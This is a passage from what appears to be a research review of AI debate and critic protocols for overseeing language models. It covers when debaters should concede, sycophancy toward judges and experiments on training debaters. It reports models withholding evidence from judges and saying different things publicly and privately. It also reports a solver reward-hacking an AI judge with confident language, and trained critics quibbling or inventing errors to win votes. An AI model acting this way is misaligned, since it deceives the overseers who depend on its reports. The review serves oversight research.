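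The number of others who hold an answer also affects whether an agent adopts it. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o agents four other answers and controlled how many were right. The agents were right 14 percent of the time when one of the four was, 61 percent when two were, and 89 percent when three were. A debater with a single opponent never faces a majority. If the protocol offers two answers and assigns both, one debater also always starts with the right one. By contrast, about half of the agents that Hao and colleagues found holding firmly to a wrong answer were in groups where no other agent had the right one.

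The results apply more directly to a critic that is free to agree with the answer it reviews. Such a critic may agree because the other model sounds sure, and its agreement may not mean that its assessment has changed. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) studied four open-weight models and found that agents that had given in to a unanimous majority still internally represented the fact behind their original answer, though in one model this was clear only when the agent could no longer see that answer.

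Giving models roles with opposing interests doesn't always protect them from pressure. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues had two agents discuss a decision, such as whether to submit a manuscript, over five rounds, without telling them to agree or to win. At each turn, an agent made a public statement and a confidential one that the other agent never saw. Normally the two statements took different sides about 3 percent of the time. When disagreeing openly could harm one agent, for example because it depended on the other for funding, that agent's statements took different sides about 40 percent of the time. The rate was 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 90 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers don't assume that the confidential statement is what the model really believes, but the audience clearly affected what it said.

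In a judged debate, only the judge has such power over a debater, not the opponent. A prompt that dwells on what the debater could lose by displeasing the judge might produce the same kind of accommodation. A debater that can't change its answer could still accommodate the judge by dropping a good objection or leaving out a quotation the judge seems to dislike. Experiments that record only final answers would miss this. Researchers could look for it by giving a debater the same transcript several times, changing only the judge's reported probability, and checking whether the debater's next speech leaves out evidence when the judge is against the debater.

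## When does a debater's persistence help the judge?

If debaters give up wrong answers more readily than right ones, a concession is evidence about which answer is right, and a rule against conceding deprives the judge of that evidence. How much this loss matters depends on what the judge can learn from debaters who keep arguing.

### What a concession is worth

Suppose a judge questions 200 consultants, half of them defending right answers and half defending wrong ones. Under questioning, 60 percent of those defending wrong answers concede, as do 20 percent of those defending right ones. Of the 80 who concede, 60 were defending wrong answers, so a consultant who concedes has a 75 percent chance of being wrong. Of the 120 who hold out, 80 are right, or 67 percent. A judge who ignored every argument, accepted the answers of consultants who held out, and rejected the rest would be right 140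 times out of 200, or 70 percent of the time.

This judge's accuracy is 50 percent plus half the gap between the two concession rates, and the gap here is 40 points. If both sides conceded equally often, the judge would learn nothing from a concession. If neither side ever conceded, the judge would have to rely on the arguments alone. The same formula applies to a debate if the judge picks whichever side held out and tosses a coin when both or neither did.

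A concession can only reflect what the debater believes, and the debater may be mistaken. Suppose a model believes the right answer 85 percent of the time, and concedes 60 percent of the time when it thinks its side is wrong and 20 percent of the time when it thinks its side is right. It will then concede 54 percent of the wrong answers it defends and 26 percent of the right ones. After a concession, a judge who started at even odds should be about 68 percent confident that the conceded answer is wrong, compared with 75 percent if the model's beliefs were always correct. Sycophancy brings the two concession rates closer together, because a judge who hasn't read the story may doubt either side, and a debater that concedes whenever the judge sounds doubtful will concede right answers too.

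Some models concede more often when they are wrong. Khan and colleagues found that models from 2023 often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. This was a particular problem on exam questions, where it is hard to make a false proof convincing. The models sometimes pointed out errors they had just put into their own arguments. Rewording a small part of the consultant's instructions produced concessions on another 3 percent of the questions.

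Khan and colleagues treated these concessions as a defect because they made the protocol look better than it was. The researchers chose the most plausible wrong answer to each question and adjusted the instructions to make conceding less likely. They also advise against telling a debater that its answer is wrong. If a debater always conceded after being told this, the judge would always be right but would learn only what the experimenter already knew.

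### Consultants who gave themselves away

Michael and colleagues give an early example of how weak advocacy can help a judge. In 2023 they collected 413 debates and consultancies about stories hidden from the judges. Most of the human advocates belonged to New York University's debate team, and the AI advocate was GPT-4. The human judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies with human advocates, and in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies with GPT-4. Adding an opponent helped when the advocates were people but made no detectable difference with GPT-4.

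The results look stranger when the consultancies are split by whether the consultant defended the right answer. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. But with GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right more often when it defended a wrong answer (87 percent) than when it defended a right one (74 percent).

GPT-4's instructions forbade it to concede, but judges could still find signs that it was defending the wrong answer. At regular meetings about what had gone wrong, participants advised one another to ask GPT-4 for a summary of the whole story, which might reveal the right answer. They also suggested asking it about the other answer and watching for quotations unrelated to its argument. Michael and colleagues think that a badly told lie, or a good argument for the other side, gave judges a clear reason to reject GPT-4's answer. When GPT-4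 was right, judges had no equally clear reason to accept its answer, because they could never be sure that it wasn't hiding something.

Skilled people make this harder for the judge. The same discussions produced advice for consultants with a wrong answer. When the judge asks for evidence on the other side, they can say there is none or offer something harmless to seem cooperative. The human consultant on *The Cool War* did the second, mentioning the arrests but leaving out the planted invoice.

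The difference between 87 and 74 percent could easily be chance, because there were only 76 GPT-4 consultancies. GPT-4's weakness as an advocate, which would explain the difference, is better documented. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human advocates did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Michael and colleagues suspect that training GPT-4 to be helpful and honest had made it a poor liar. A judge who relies on this weakness will do worse as models become better advocates, or if developers train them to win.

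In the human sessions, the consultant had withheld the key evidence in 52 percent of the consultancies that judges got wrong. In 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence. Michael and colleagues expect greater skill to make withheld evidence a worse problem in consultancy and missed evidence less common in debate. However, each percentage is based on only about 25 mistakes, and a more skilled honest debater would also face a more skilled opponent.

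### Making the advocates more persuasive

Khan and colleagues tested this prediction by varying how persuasive the debaters were. In one method, a model wrote up to 32 versions of each argument and another model picked the version most likely to persuade the judge. They used this and similar methods to build 20 debaters from four language models. They then ran a tournament between the debaters and rated their persuasiveness with the Elo system used in chess.

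More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants, who argue without an opponent, made it less accurate. Every debater did better defending the right answer than the wrong one, and this advantage grew with persuasiveness. For consultants, greater persuasiveness helped wrong answers more than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models were already good at defending right answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

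With the most persuasive advocates, human judges were right in 88 percent of debates and 78 percent of consultancies. An AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was right in 76 percent of debates and 54 percent of consultancies. When Khan and colleagues used weaker models as debaters, human judges were less accurate than in any of the debates between GPT-4 models, though the questions differed.

Concessions by the side defending the wrong answer probably account for some of the accuracy in these debates, but they are unlikely to explain why accuracy rose. Choosing the most persuasive of many arguments should weed out the ones that concede, so better debaters probably conceded less often.

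These experiments support persistence when an able opponent is there to answer, but they don't show that a debater should go on indefinitely. When Khan and colleagues extended debates to up to six rounds, a strong AI judge became no more accurate, and a weaker one, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became clearly less accurate after the second round. Consultancy did improve with more rounds, mainly because the judge kept asking questions and consultants with wrong answers became less convincing.

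The experiment also needed more than skilled debaters. Khan and colleagues warn that their results depend on models that tend to be honest, and that debate may not work as well with deceptive ones. The experiment also relied on the debaters being able to prove what the story said.

### Evidence the judge can check

Khan and colleagues tested the value of verified quotations by running the debates with both arguments and quotations, with arguments only, and with quotations only. The judge did worst with arguments only, because a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. The judge did best with quotations only, so the debaters' own words helped the wrong side more than the right one.

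What a persistent debater adds to the record matters more than how long it talks. A second verified quotation is more useful to the judge than a second explanation of the first, which may only present the same evidence more persuasively. Khan and colleagues found that the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly in 67 percent of the debates that human judges got wrong. Often the debater never quoted a passage in the story that would have settled the question.

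In Liu and colleagues' debates about detective stories, judges had less information. Each judge read one debate and decided which of two suspects was guilty. The debaters had instructions not to invent facts, but the judges depended on them for an account of the story. Both sides argued to the end, and neither could concede.

As the section on theory described, rewriting one side in a manipulative style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward it. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding, but none was reliable on its own. Speaking order seems to have mattered more. The first speaker won 63 percent of the verdicts when it accused the real culprit and 59 percent when it didn't, so participants were right 41 percent of the time when the correct side spoke second.

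If the two groups were about equal in size, the participants were right only about 52 percent of the time after hearing two determined advocates, barely better than chance. This was partly because the researchers picked as the second suspect the innocent person whom earlier readers had most often thought guilty. There were only four stories, and in each one the same side always spoke first, so some of the effect of speaking order may come from the stories themselves.

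The 30 percent of participants who could later say which side used the manipulation chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Focusing on physical evidence may have helped them, or careful readers may both look for it and reach better verdicts. Either way, for persistence to help the judge, a protocol should give debaters a reason to persist with evidence, for instance by allowing an extra turn only to a debater that has a new quotation.

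### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the hidden-story experiments began with no opinion. In most real disputes judges do have one, and a debater has to decide whether to keep arguing against it. To test judges with prior opinions, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o acted as debater or consultant and could cite reference sources.

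Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy left it about the same, going from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. In the 223 consultancies where the consultant argued against the judge's initial answer, judges gave up a wrong answer 75 percent of the time and a right answer 51 percent of the time. Persistence was therefore more persuasive when the consultant was right. But the judges were right more often than not to begin with, so a consultant who opposed them was usually wrong, and judges abandoned 71 right answers while correcting 62 wrong ones.

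Judges with mainstream views switched from right to wrong answers in 8.6 percent of debates and 22.9 percent of consultancies, where nobody argued the other side. They switched from wrong to right in about 15 percent of both. Debate therefore helped these judges only because someone defended the answer they already had when it was correct. Among skeptical judges, debate did not do reliably better than consultancy.

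In 2026, Carro and colleagues asked people about new technologies that few of them knew much about. Some participants believed, for instance, that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated whether American policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market for such aircraft or had only supported exploratory research. To keep the two positions from converging, the researchers made the debater with the false claim argue throughout as if the aircraft had never existed.

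Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change too small to be reliable. The consultants also had to follow the rule of keeping to one line of argument, so the rule did no good without an opponent. Every debate used the rule, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed to the gain. The debate group had also started well below 50 percent, which left more room for improvement. In another group, which read debates before discussing them, accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent, but that gain was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

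AI judges gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Carro and colleagues note that the larger models probably knew most of the facts already, and suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. In earlier work, Khan and colleagues replaced the hidden story with exam questions and similarly found that Claude 2 did no better after reading a debate between two copies of the stronger GPT-4 than it did alone.

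Carro and colleagues also gave some AI judges a true or false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 became more accurate after a debate if its belief was true (from 91 to 93 percent) and less accurate if it was false (from 13 to 8 percent). When both debaters persist, a judge with a fixed view can find support for it whether it is true or false. A single consultant had the opposite effect on Claude, lowering its accuracy from 92 to 75 percent when its belief was true and raising it from 11 to 21 percent when it was false. Unlike Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate after a debate when its belief was false (from 4 to 20 percent). The judges' instructions also told them to answer from the perspective they had been given, which may partly explain why some held to their beliefs.

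### When persistence is worth more than a concession

None of these experiments compared debaters who were free to concede with debaters who were not, so they offer only indirect evidence about persistence. As a rough comparison, the last column of this table uses the formula for concessions to show how far apart the two concession rates would have to be for a judge who ignored the arguments to do as well as the judges who heard them.

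| Debates | Judge accuracy | Concession gap needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 76 points |
| Human debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 68 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, AI judge (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 52 points |
| GPT-4o debaters, human judges with strong views (Rahman and colleagues) | 70% | 40 points |
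| Claude Opus 4.5 debaters, human judges (Carro and colleagues) | 58% | 15 points |

Debaters are unlikely to produce a gap as large as those in the first two rows. A model that believes the right answer 85 percent of the time could produce a gap of at most 70 points, and only if it conceded exactly when it thought its side was wrong. In these debates, both sides had read the story, software checked their quotations, and the judges could follow the argument. A debater that stopped early would have hurt the judge more than its concession helped.

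In the last row, a gap of only 15 points would do as well as the debate. The debaters were much more capable than those in the other experiments, but the judges had no text to check their claims against. In that setting, a developer gives up little by letting debaters concede, provided they concede because of the evidence and not because the judge seems unconvinced.

A judge can also use both kinds of evidence if the concession comes after the arguments. In *The Cool War*, a candid Debater B could quote Pashkov's remark about disturbances close to the United States, hear about the planted invoice, and then admit it had no answer. The judge would lose nothing from this late concession, whereas an earlier one could have kept the remark out of the debate.

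Without an able opponent, persistence is much harder to justify. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when the consultant argued against it. A consultant's refusal to concede may show only that it is good at defending its assigned answer. Verified quotations don't solve this, because the consultant chooses which ones to show. A capable judge can press for the missing passages, but in Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges failed to extract the key evidence in 74 percent of the consultancies they got wrong.

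## Should a debater choose its side or be free to agree?

A debater's stance can be evidence of which answer is right only if the debater had some say in it. The debater has none when the protocol assigns both sides and forbids conceding. Experimenters have tried two ways of giving debaters a say. In open debate, one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other must oppose it. In the proposer-critic debates that Elasky and colleagues ran, one model writes an answer and a second decides whether to agree with it.

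### An unfairly weak opponent for debate

Most of the experiments described so far compare debate with a consultant who defends a wrong answer half the time. A judge who believed everything such a consultant said would be right 50 percent of the time, however good the model was. If the model chose its own answers and was right 84 percent of the time, the same judge would be too. So debate may look good partly because the rules force the consultant to defend wrong answers so often.

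AI judges can be gullible. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with their consultant 72 percent of the time, so they retrained it on human verdicts before using it as a judge.

Making a model defend an assigned answer can also make consultancy look more effective than it is, because the model may reveal that the answer is wrong while arguing for it. GPT-4 seems to have done this in the experiments by Michael and colleagues. The error might have been harder to catch if the model had chosen the wrong answer itself, believing it was right.

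### Letting one debater choose

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran the first systematic test of what changes when a debater may choose its side. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets. For three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't read. Five others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, with nothing hidden from the judge, and the ninth combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated in the main experiments. It also served as a judge, along with three weaker models, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

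With assigned sides, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on all three types of question. Debate's advantage over judges answering alone was less consistent. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, though reading the article would have helped more. On the text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no reliable difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and left Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate than when they answered alone.

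Kenton and colleagues built the open versions from sessions they had already run. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly and treated its answer as its choice. They then selected the consultancies in which it had happened to defend that answer. In each debate, they labeled the copy defending that answer as the one that had chosen its side. The model's choices were right on 88 percent of the questions with articles, 84 percent of the other text questions and 71 percent of the questions with images.

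Judges accepted wrong choices much less often in open debate than in open consultancy, but they also rejected more of the right ones, and their overall accuracy was no better. On the questions with articles, judges did better after open consultancy. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well after either, and the weaker judges did better after consultancy.

An invented example shows how a judge can be more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy, but less accurate than with open consultancy, even though debate catches more mistakes. Suppose the model chooses the right answer 84 percent of the time. After hearing a consultant, the judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones. After a debate, the judge accepts 80 percent of the model's right choices and 35 percent of its wrong ones.

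| Protocol | Judge accuracy | Model's mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | 65% | – |
| Open consultancy | 82% | 40% |
| Debate | 78% | 65% |
| Accepting the model's choice unheard | 84% | 0% |

The judge is equally gullible in both kinds of consultancy, so the 17-point difference comes entirely from how often the consultant is wrong. If the model were right only 60 percent of the time, debate would be more accurate than open consultancy, at 74 percent versus 70 percent.

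In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, forced advocacy accounted for all of debate's advantage in overall accuracy, but not for its advantage in catching mistakes. This doesn't apply to every experiment. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people who read debates improved on their own first answers by 7 points, which a weak baseline can't explain.

### Hearing both sides without a reply

Arnesen and colleagues had debaters argue about stories the judge could not see. To split debate's advantage over assigned consultancy into parts, they added two intermediate protocols. In one, the judge scored a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers averaged the results. In the other, the judge read both consultants side by side, but neither consultant had seen the other's writing.

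Judges were right 68 percent of the time with a single consultant, 72 percent with the averaged scores, 75 percent with the two consultants side by side, and 77 percent with a debate. Of the nine points that debate gained over a single consultant, seven came from hearing a case for each answer and at most two from the debaters' chance to respond to each other. So an advocate assigned the wrong answer did much less harm when the judge also heard the case for the right one.

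One argument for assigning sides is that it guarantees the judge hears both cases. But assignment gives the debaters little reason to keep answering each other.

### When the judge knows who chose

Because Kenton and colleagues relabeled existing transcripts, their judges could not know that one debater was defending the model's own choice. The experiment therefore couldn't measure how much knowing this would help a judge.

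The model's choice of side might be too strong as evidence. Suppose the model's choices are right 84 percent of the time, and a debate between assigned sides points to the right answer 75 percent of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, a judge who finds the other debater more convincing should still be 64 percent confident in the model's choice. Such a judge would overrule the model only after an unusually decisive debate. That is sensible if the judge only wants to be right as often as possible, but it makes the debate much less useful for finding the model's mistakes.

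A debater's choice also isn't always its honest opinion. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, models often picked the side they expected the judge to like. A debater rewarded for winning has a similar reason to pick whichever answer is easier to defend. This is harmless when the truth is easier to defend, but when a judge's bias favors a false answer, a debater free to choose can pick it every time, whereas a coin flip would assign it only half the time.

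Letting a debater choose its side has an advantage on problems that need a long calculation. An assigned debater has little reason to show the judge a calculation that may contradict its side. A debater that can choose may do the calculation first and then defend the result.

If the rules allow concessions, the judge also learns different things from each side's concession. The opponent had to argue against the answer the model prefers, so its concession mostly shows that the model still prefers that answer. When the debater that chose its answer concedes, it gives up the answer it preferred, probably because of what it has just read.

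### A critic that may agree

In Elasky and colleagues' debates, the proposer and critic could not change their positions after stating them, and both could win or both could lose. The baseline was open consultancy, where the proposer defended its solution with no critic, so neither protocol forced a participant to defend an answer it rejected.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. The judge saw the whole problem, and a hidden test or grid determined whether the solution was right. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last column of the table shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the solution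 itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over open consultancy | Judge checked for itself: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% / 31% |
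| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% / 53% |

In the pairings where debate helped, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when shown only the solution, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges tended to summarize what the critic had written. These two conditions held together or failed together in all five pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough.

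The size of the gain depended on how well the judge did without a critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge in the first row with a copy of the 122B debater, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The new judge scored 11 points higher than the original after consultancy and about the same after debate. Giving the original judge simpler instructions also cut the gain, to 7.3 points. The longer instructions, which among other things told it to treat the proposer's defense as biased, had made its verdicts on consultancies worse. So even a consultant that chooses its own answer can be an unfairly weak baseline if the judge's instructions are poor.

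Adding a second consultant didn't work as well as adding a critic. Elasky and colleagues had another copy of the model write and defend its own solution to the programming problems. This made no detectable difference with the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's score by 5.6 points. Two consultants did nearly as well as a debate in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, but the rules made them defend opposite answers. A second advocate seems to help when it has to defend a competing answer or examine the first one, but not when it only adds another confident solution.

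### What the critic's agreement is worth

Suppose a proposer writes 100 answers, of which 16 are wrong. A critic that is required to attack will object to all 100, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objects and has to work out from the arguments alone which 16 objections are sound.

Suppose 16 of 100 answers are wrong, and a critic that is free to agree objects to eight of the wrong answers and four of the right ones. An answer it objects to then has a 67 percent chance of being wrong, compared with 9 percent for an answer it agrees with. But the judge hears no argument against the other eight wrong answers, and probably trusts them more because the critic agreed with them.

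The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment erred mostly by approving wrong solutions, rather than by inventing objections to right ones. Where debate helped, the judges' scores were within 3 points of the critics' own, so the judges picked up most of what the critics knew and probably many of their mistakes too.

The Opus pairing shows how a critic's agreement can help a judge. When Opus 4.5 judged puzzle solutions alone, it rejected many correct ones. After it read the critic's opening speech, it accepted 33 percentage points more of the correct solutions and 8.5 points more of the incorrect ones. A critic required to attack could not have endorsed those correct solutions, though the judge might at best have noticed that the critic's objections were weak.

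Elasky and colleagues didn't test a critic that had to attack, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the freedom to agree. An independent critic might have helped almost as much if it had been required to look for faults.

### Do the later rounds help?

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict on 94 to 99 percent of tasks whether they read the whole debate or only the critic's opening. The other experiments had similar results. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three turns to one with no significant effect. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges of one-turn debates, in which neither debater could respond to the other, were as accurate as judges of two-turn debates.

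These results count against requiring debaters to keep arguing just for the sake of it. But they don't show that a debater should concede early, because each side in all of these debates had already made its case in the opening. If the critic had dropped its objection before stating it because the proposer sounded sure, the debate would have lost the speech that produced the whole gain.

The rules may also have kept the later speeches from being useful. Elasky and colleagues didn't let debaters change position, so a critic whose objection had failed could only defend it or go quiet. If it could have withdrawn the objection, the judge would have learned something new from the second round.

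The judges in these debates also couldn't ask questions. In the human debate about *The Cool War*, the judge's questions in later rounds brought out the line about the invoice. But when Elasky and colleagues let judges ask questions in a preliminary test with one model, they found no significant effect on accuracy.

Sometimes the judge hears the decisive point but fails to use it. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often already identified the flaw in the other side's argument. Repeating the objection might not have helped the judge. Having the judge work through the disputed step, as the judges in the three successful pairings did, would probably help more.

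### Which arrangement suits which purpose

A critic that is free to agree seems best for checking a single answer before use, because it needs only one speech and its verdict is itself evidence. But the developer should first test the critic and the judge on similar questions with known answers, as Elasky and colleagues recommend, because a critic that is no better than the judge uses extra resources and may stop the judge from checking for itself.

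Assigned sides remain the better choice for measuring how well judges can tell truth from falsehood. They ensure that the judge sees an argument for the wrong answer on every question, even when the model would never have chosen it. Experimenters should still report how the judge does with a consultant that chooses its own side, since that is closer to how people use a model.

In training, the model should choose its own answer. Otherwise it spends half its practice defending wrong answers it might never have given. Rewarding a wrong answer is the most harmful error because it teaches the model that flawed work is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. In the invented example above, 11 percent of the answers the judge accepts after open consultancy are wrong, compared with 8 percent after debate, even though the consultancy judge is more accurate overall. This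 favors having a second model, the critic, look for faults in the answer. The critic's stance will be informative only if its reward doesn't push it to attack every answer. In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues assigned no sides but rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected the answer.

Questions without a known answer are the hardest case. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will help with tasks such as judging research proposals, but they tested only tasks that a program could grade. Without an answer key, a developer can't measure how often the critic approves wrong answers, and two copies of one model may agree because they share a mistake. For example, if an AI agent computes three hundred subgroup statistics and reports only the most surprising one, a copy that would have done the same may see nothing to criticize. Assigning the copy to argue that the finding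 is spurious gives it a reason to read the agent's log.

A protocol for such questions could use both kinds of evidence. The developer would first ask the critic for its honest view, before arguing a side could change it. If the critic agreed with the answer, a fresh copy of the critic would have to make the best case against the answer. The judge would reach a provisional verdict from the arguments and only then learn the critic's view, so that the judge couldn't rely on the critic's agreement instead of examining the answer. None of these experiments tried this, and it would require at least one extra speech per question. A developer could limit the extra work by assigning an opponent to only a random share of the answers on which the models agree.

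## What does training do to a debater's willingness to concede?

The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment had not been trained to win. They were free to agree with the answers they reviewed, and they often did. Training with debate rewards each debater according to the verdict, so a critic that loses votes by agreeing has an incentive to stop. Kenton and colleagues saw this happen in their 2026 training experiments, even though they had told the critic to confirm correct answers.

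### A solver, a critic and a judge that stays the same

The experiments, published in August 2026, deal with reward hacking. When an AI judge supplies the reward in training, a model can learn what the judge mistakes for a right answer. Its reward then goes up while its answers get worse.

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The model acted either as a solver, writing a solution, or as a critic, writing a short critique of one. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether the solver's final answer was correct and received no training in the experiment. On its own, the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that rate but soon passed it, as a new model might overtake the older one that a developer uses to supervise it.

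The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's. The researchers had an answer key, but in the main experiment they used it only to measure accuracy. For comparison, they also trained a solver with no critic, and another whose reward came from the answer key instead of the judge.

Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. With the answer key, it peaked at 77.3 percent, so adding the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues care more about the stability. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they can't know when to stop training.

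The judge's verdicts also continued to track which answers were correct when a critic was present. Without a critic, that link gradually weakened because the solver had learned to win votes with confident language and other tricks unrelated to the mathematics. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

### The critic that stopped agreeing

Kenton and colleagues wrote two sets of instructions for the critic. In the first, the critic was an "Honest Broker" whose "primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost". If the solver was right, the critic was supposed to say so and stop. In the second, the critic had to present the strongest possible evidence against the solution. If it found no error, it was not supposed to call the solution correct, since it might have missed something, but to tell the judge which part to check most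 carefully.

Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did late in training, when the two sets of instructions led to the same behavior. The critics pointed out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, which convinced the judge. They also quibbled over the wording of problems, which sometimes won them a few votes but seldom a majority.

Kenton and colleagues don't report how often the critics conceded at each stage, so the size of the change is unknown. Only one of the four debate runs in their main comparison used the attacking instructions.

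Two published transcripts from the second half of training show what the change means for a judge. In one, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression and gave a value that the expression can't reach. The critic correctly declared the solution wrong and named the "single, outcome-changing error".

In the other, the solver had to find every x for which log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x are consecutive terms of a geometric sequence. It correctly answered 64 and 1/4. The critic again claimed that the solver had made a "single, outcome-changing error", this time a contradiction in how it treated the case where the first term is zero. The solver had checked that case separately and correctly. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

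The critic kept the phrase about a single error from its instructions but dropped the duty to confirm correct work. Its sound and unsound objections now opened in almost the same way, so the judge had to check the mathematics to tell them apart. This judge could do that, but in a hidden-story debate, a judge who hasn't read the story often can't.

The judge's instructions warned that the critic had orders to find flaws even in correct solutions. The honest brokers had no such orders, but by the end of training they generally did this anyway.

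### Why the payoff beats the instruction

When the solver's answer is right, a critic that concedes gets no reward, because all eight of the judge's votes go to the solver. If the critic instead quibbles and wins one vote, it gets a reward of 0.125.

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored above average. Suppose the model writes eight critiques of this solution, six that concede and two that quibble. The average reward is about 0.03, so both quibbles score above average and all six concessions score below it. The update makes the model slightly more likely to quibble, and the same thing happens on the next correct solution.

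If the solver's answer is wrong, the critic loses even more by conceding, because a sound objection might have won all eight votes. Conceding is therefore better only if an objection would make the judge trust the solver more.

The instruction to be candid influences what the critic writes at the start of training, but the reward depends only on the judge's votes and a few rules about length and format, so the critic is not penalized for ignoring the instruction.

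Instructions to be dishonest can fail for the same reason. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to hide a mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily. Then it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problem, because right answers won more votes. Its accuracy peaked at about the usual level.

A critic instructed to mislead the judge didn't become more truthful. Kenton and colleagues paired it with a weakened version of the judge, which couldn't reason privately and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. The critic invented errors throughout training because the judge believed them. The same kind of reward therefore made the solver more truthful but left the critic as deceptive as before, depending on whether the judge could tell true claims from false ones.

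### Word limits, draws and an answer key

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long answers. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with larger penalties for going further over. All three limits kept training stable, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

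A short limit also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error. It reduces what the critic can gain from an unfounded objection, but it doesn't give the critic a reason to concede.

Rewarding agreement would make a critic more willing to concede. If the critic received a guaranteed reward of 0.3 for accepting a solution, it would object only when it expected more than 30 percent of the votes. It would therefore accept a correct solution if a quibble would earn it only 0.125. But it would also accept a wrong solution if it couldn't make the error clear to the judge in 100 words, so its concessions would partly reflect its opinion of the judge.

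Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in some preliminary experiments, but the results were no better than training without a critic, and possibly worse. They don't say how they scored a draw, so it is hard to tell whether allowing draws doesn't work or only their version of it failed.

Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding the critic for accuracy, using the answer key and a fixed solver. They rewarded one critic for correctly saying whether the solution was right. It learned to do this reasonably well, so the model can often tell when it should concede. They rewarded another critic when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones. This critic improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too erratic to provide a clear signal, or too difficult to change.

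Both rewards need an answer key, which a developer won't have for the tasks that debate is meant for. The developer could train the critic on questions with known answers and hope that the habit of conceding carries over to the tasks without them.

### Agreeing first and attacking last

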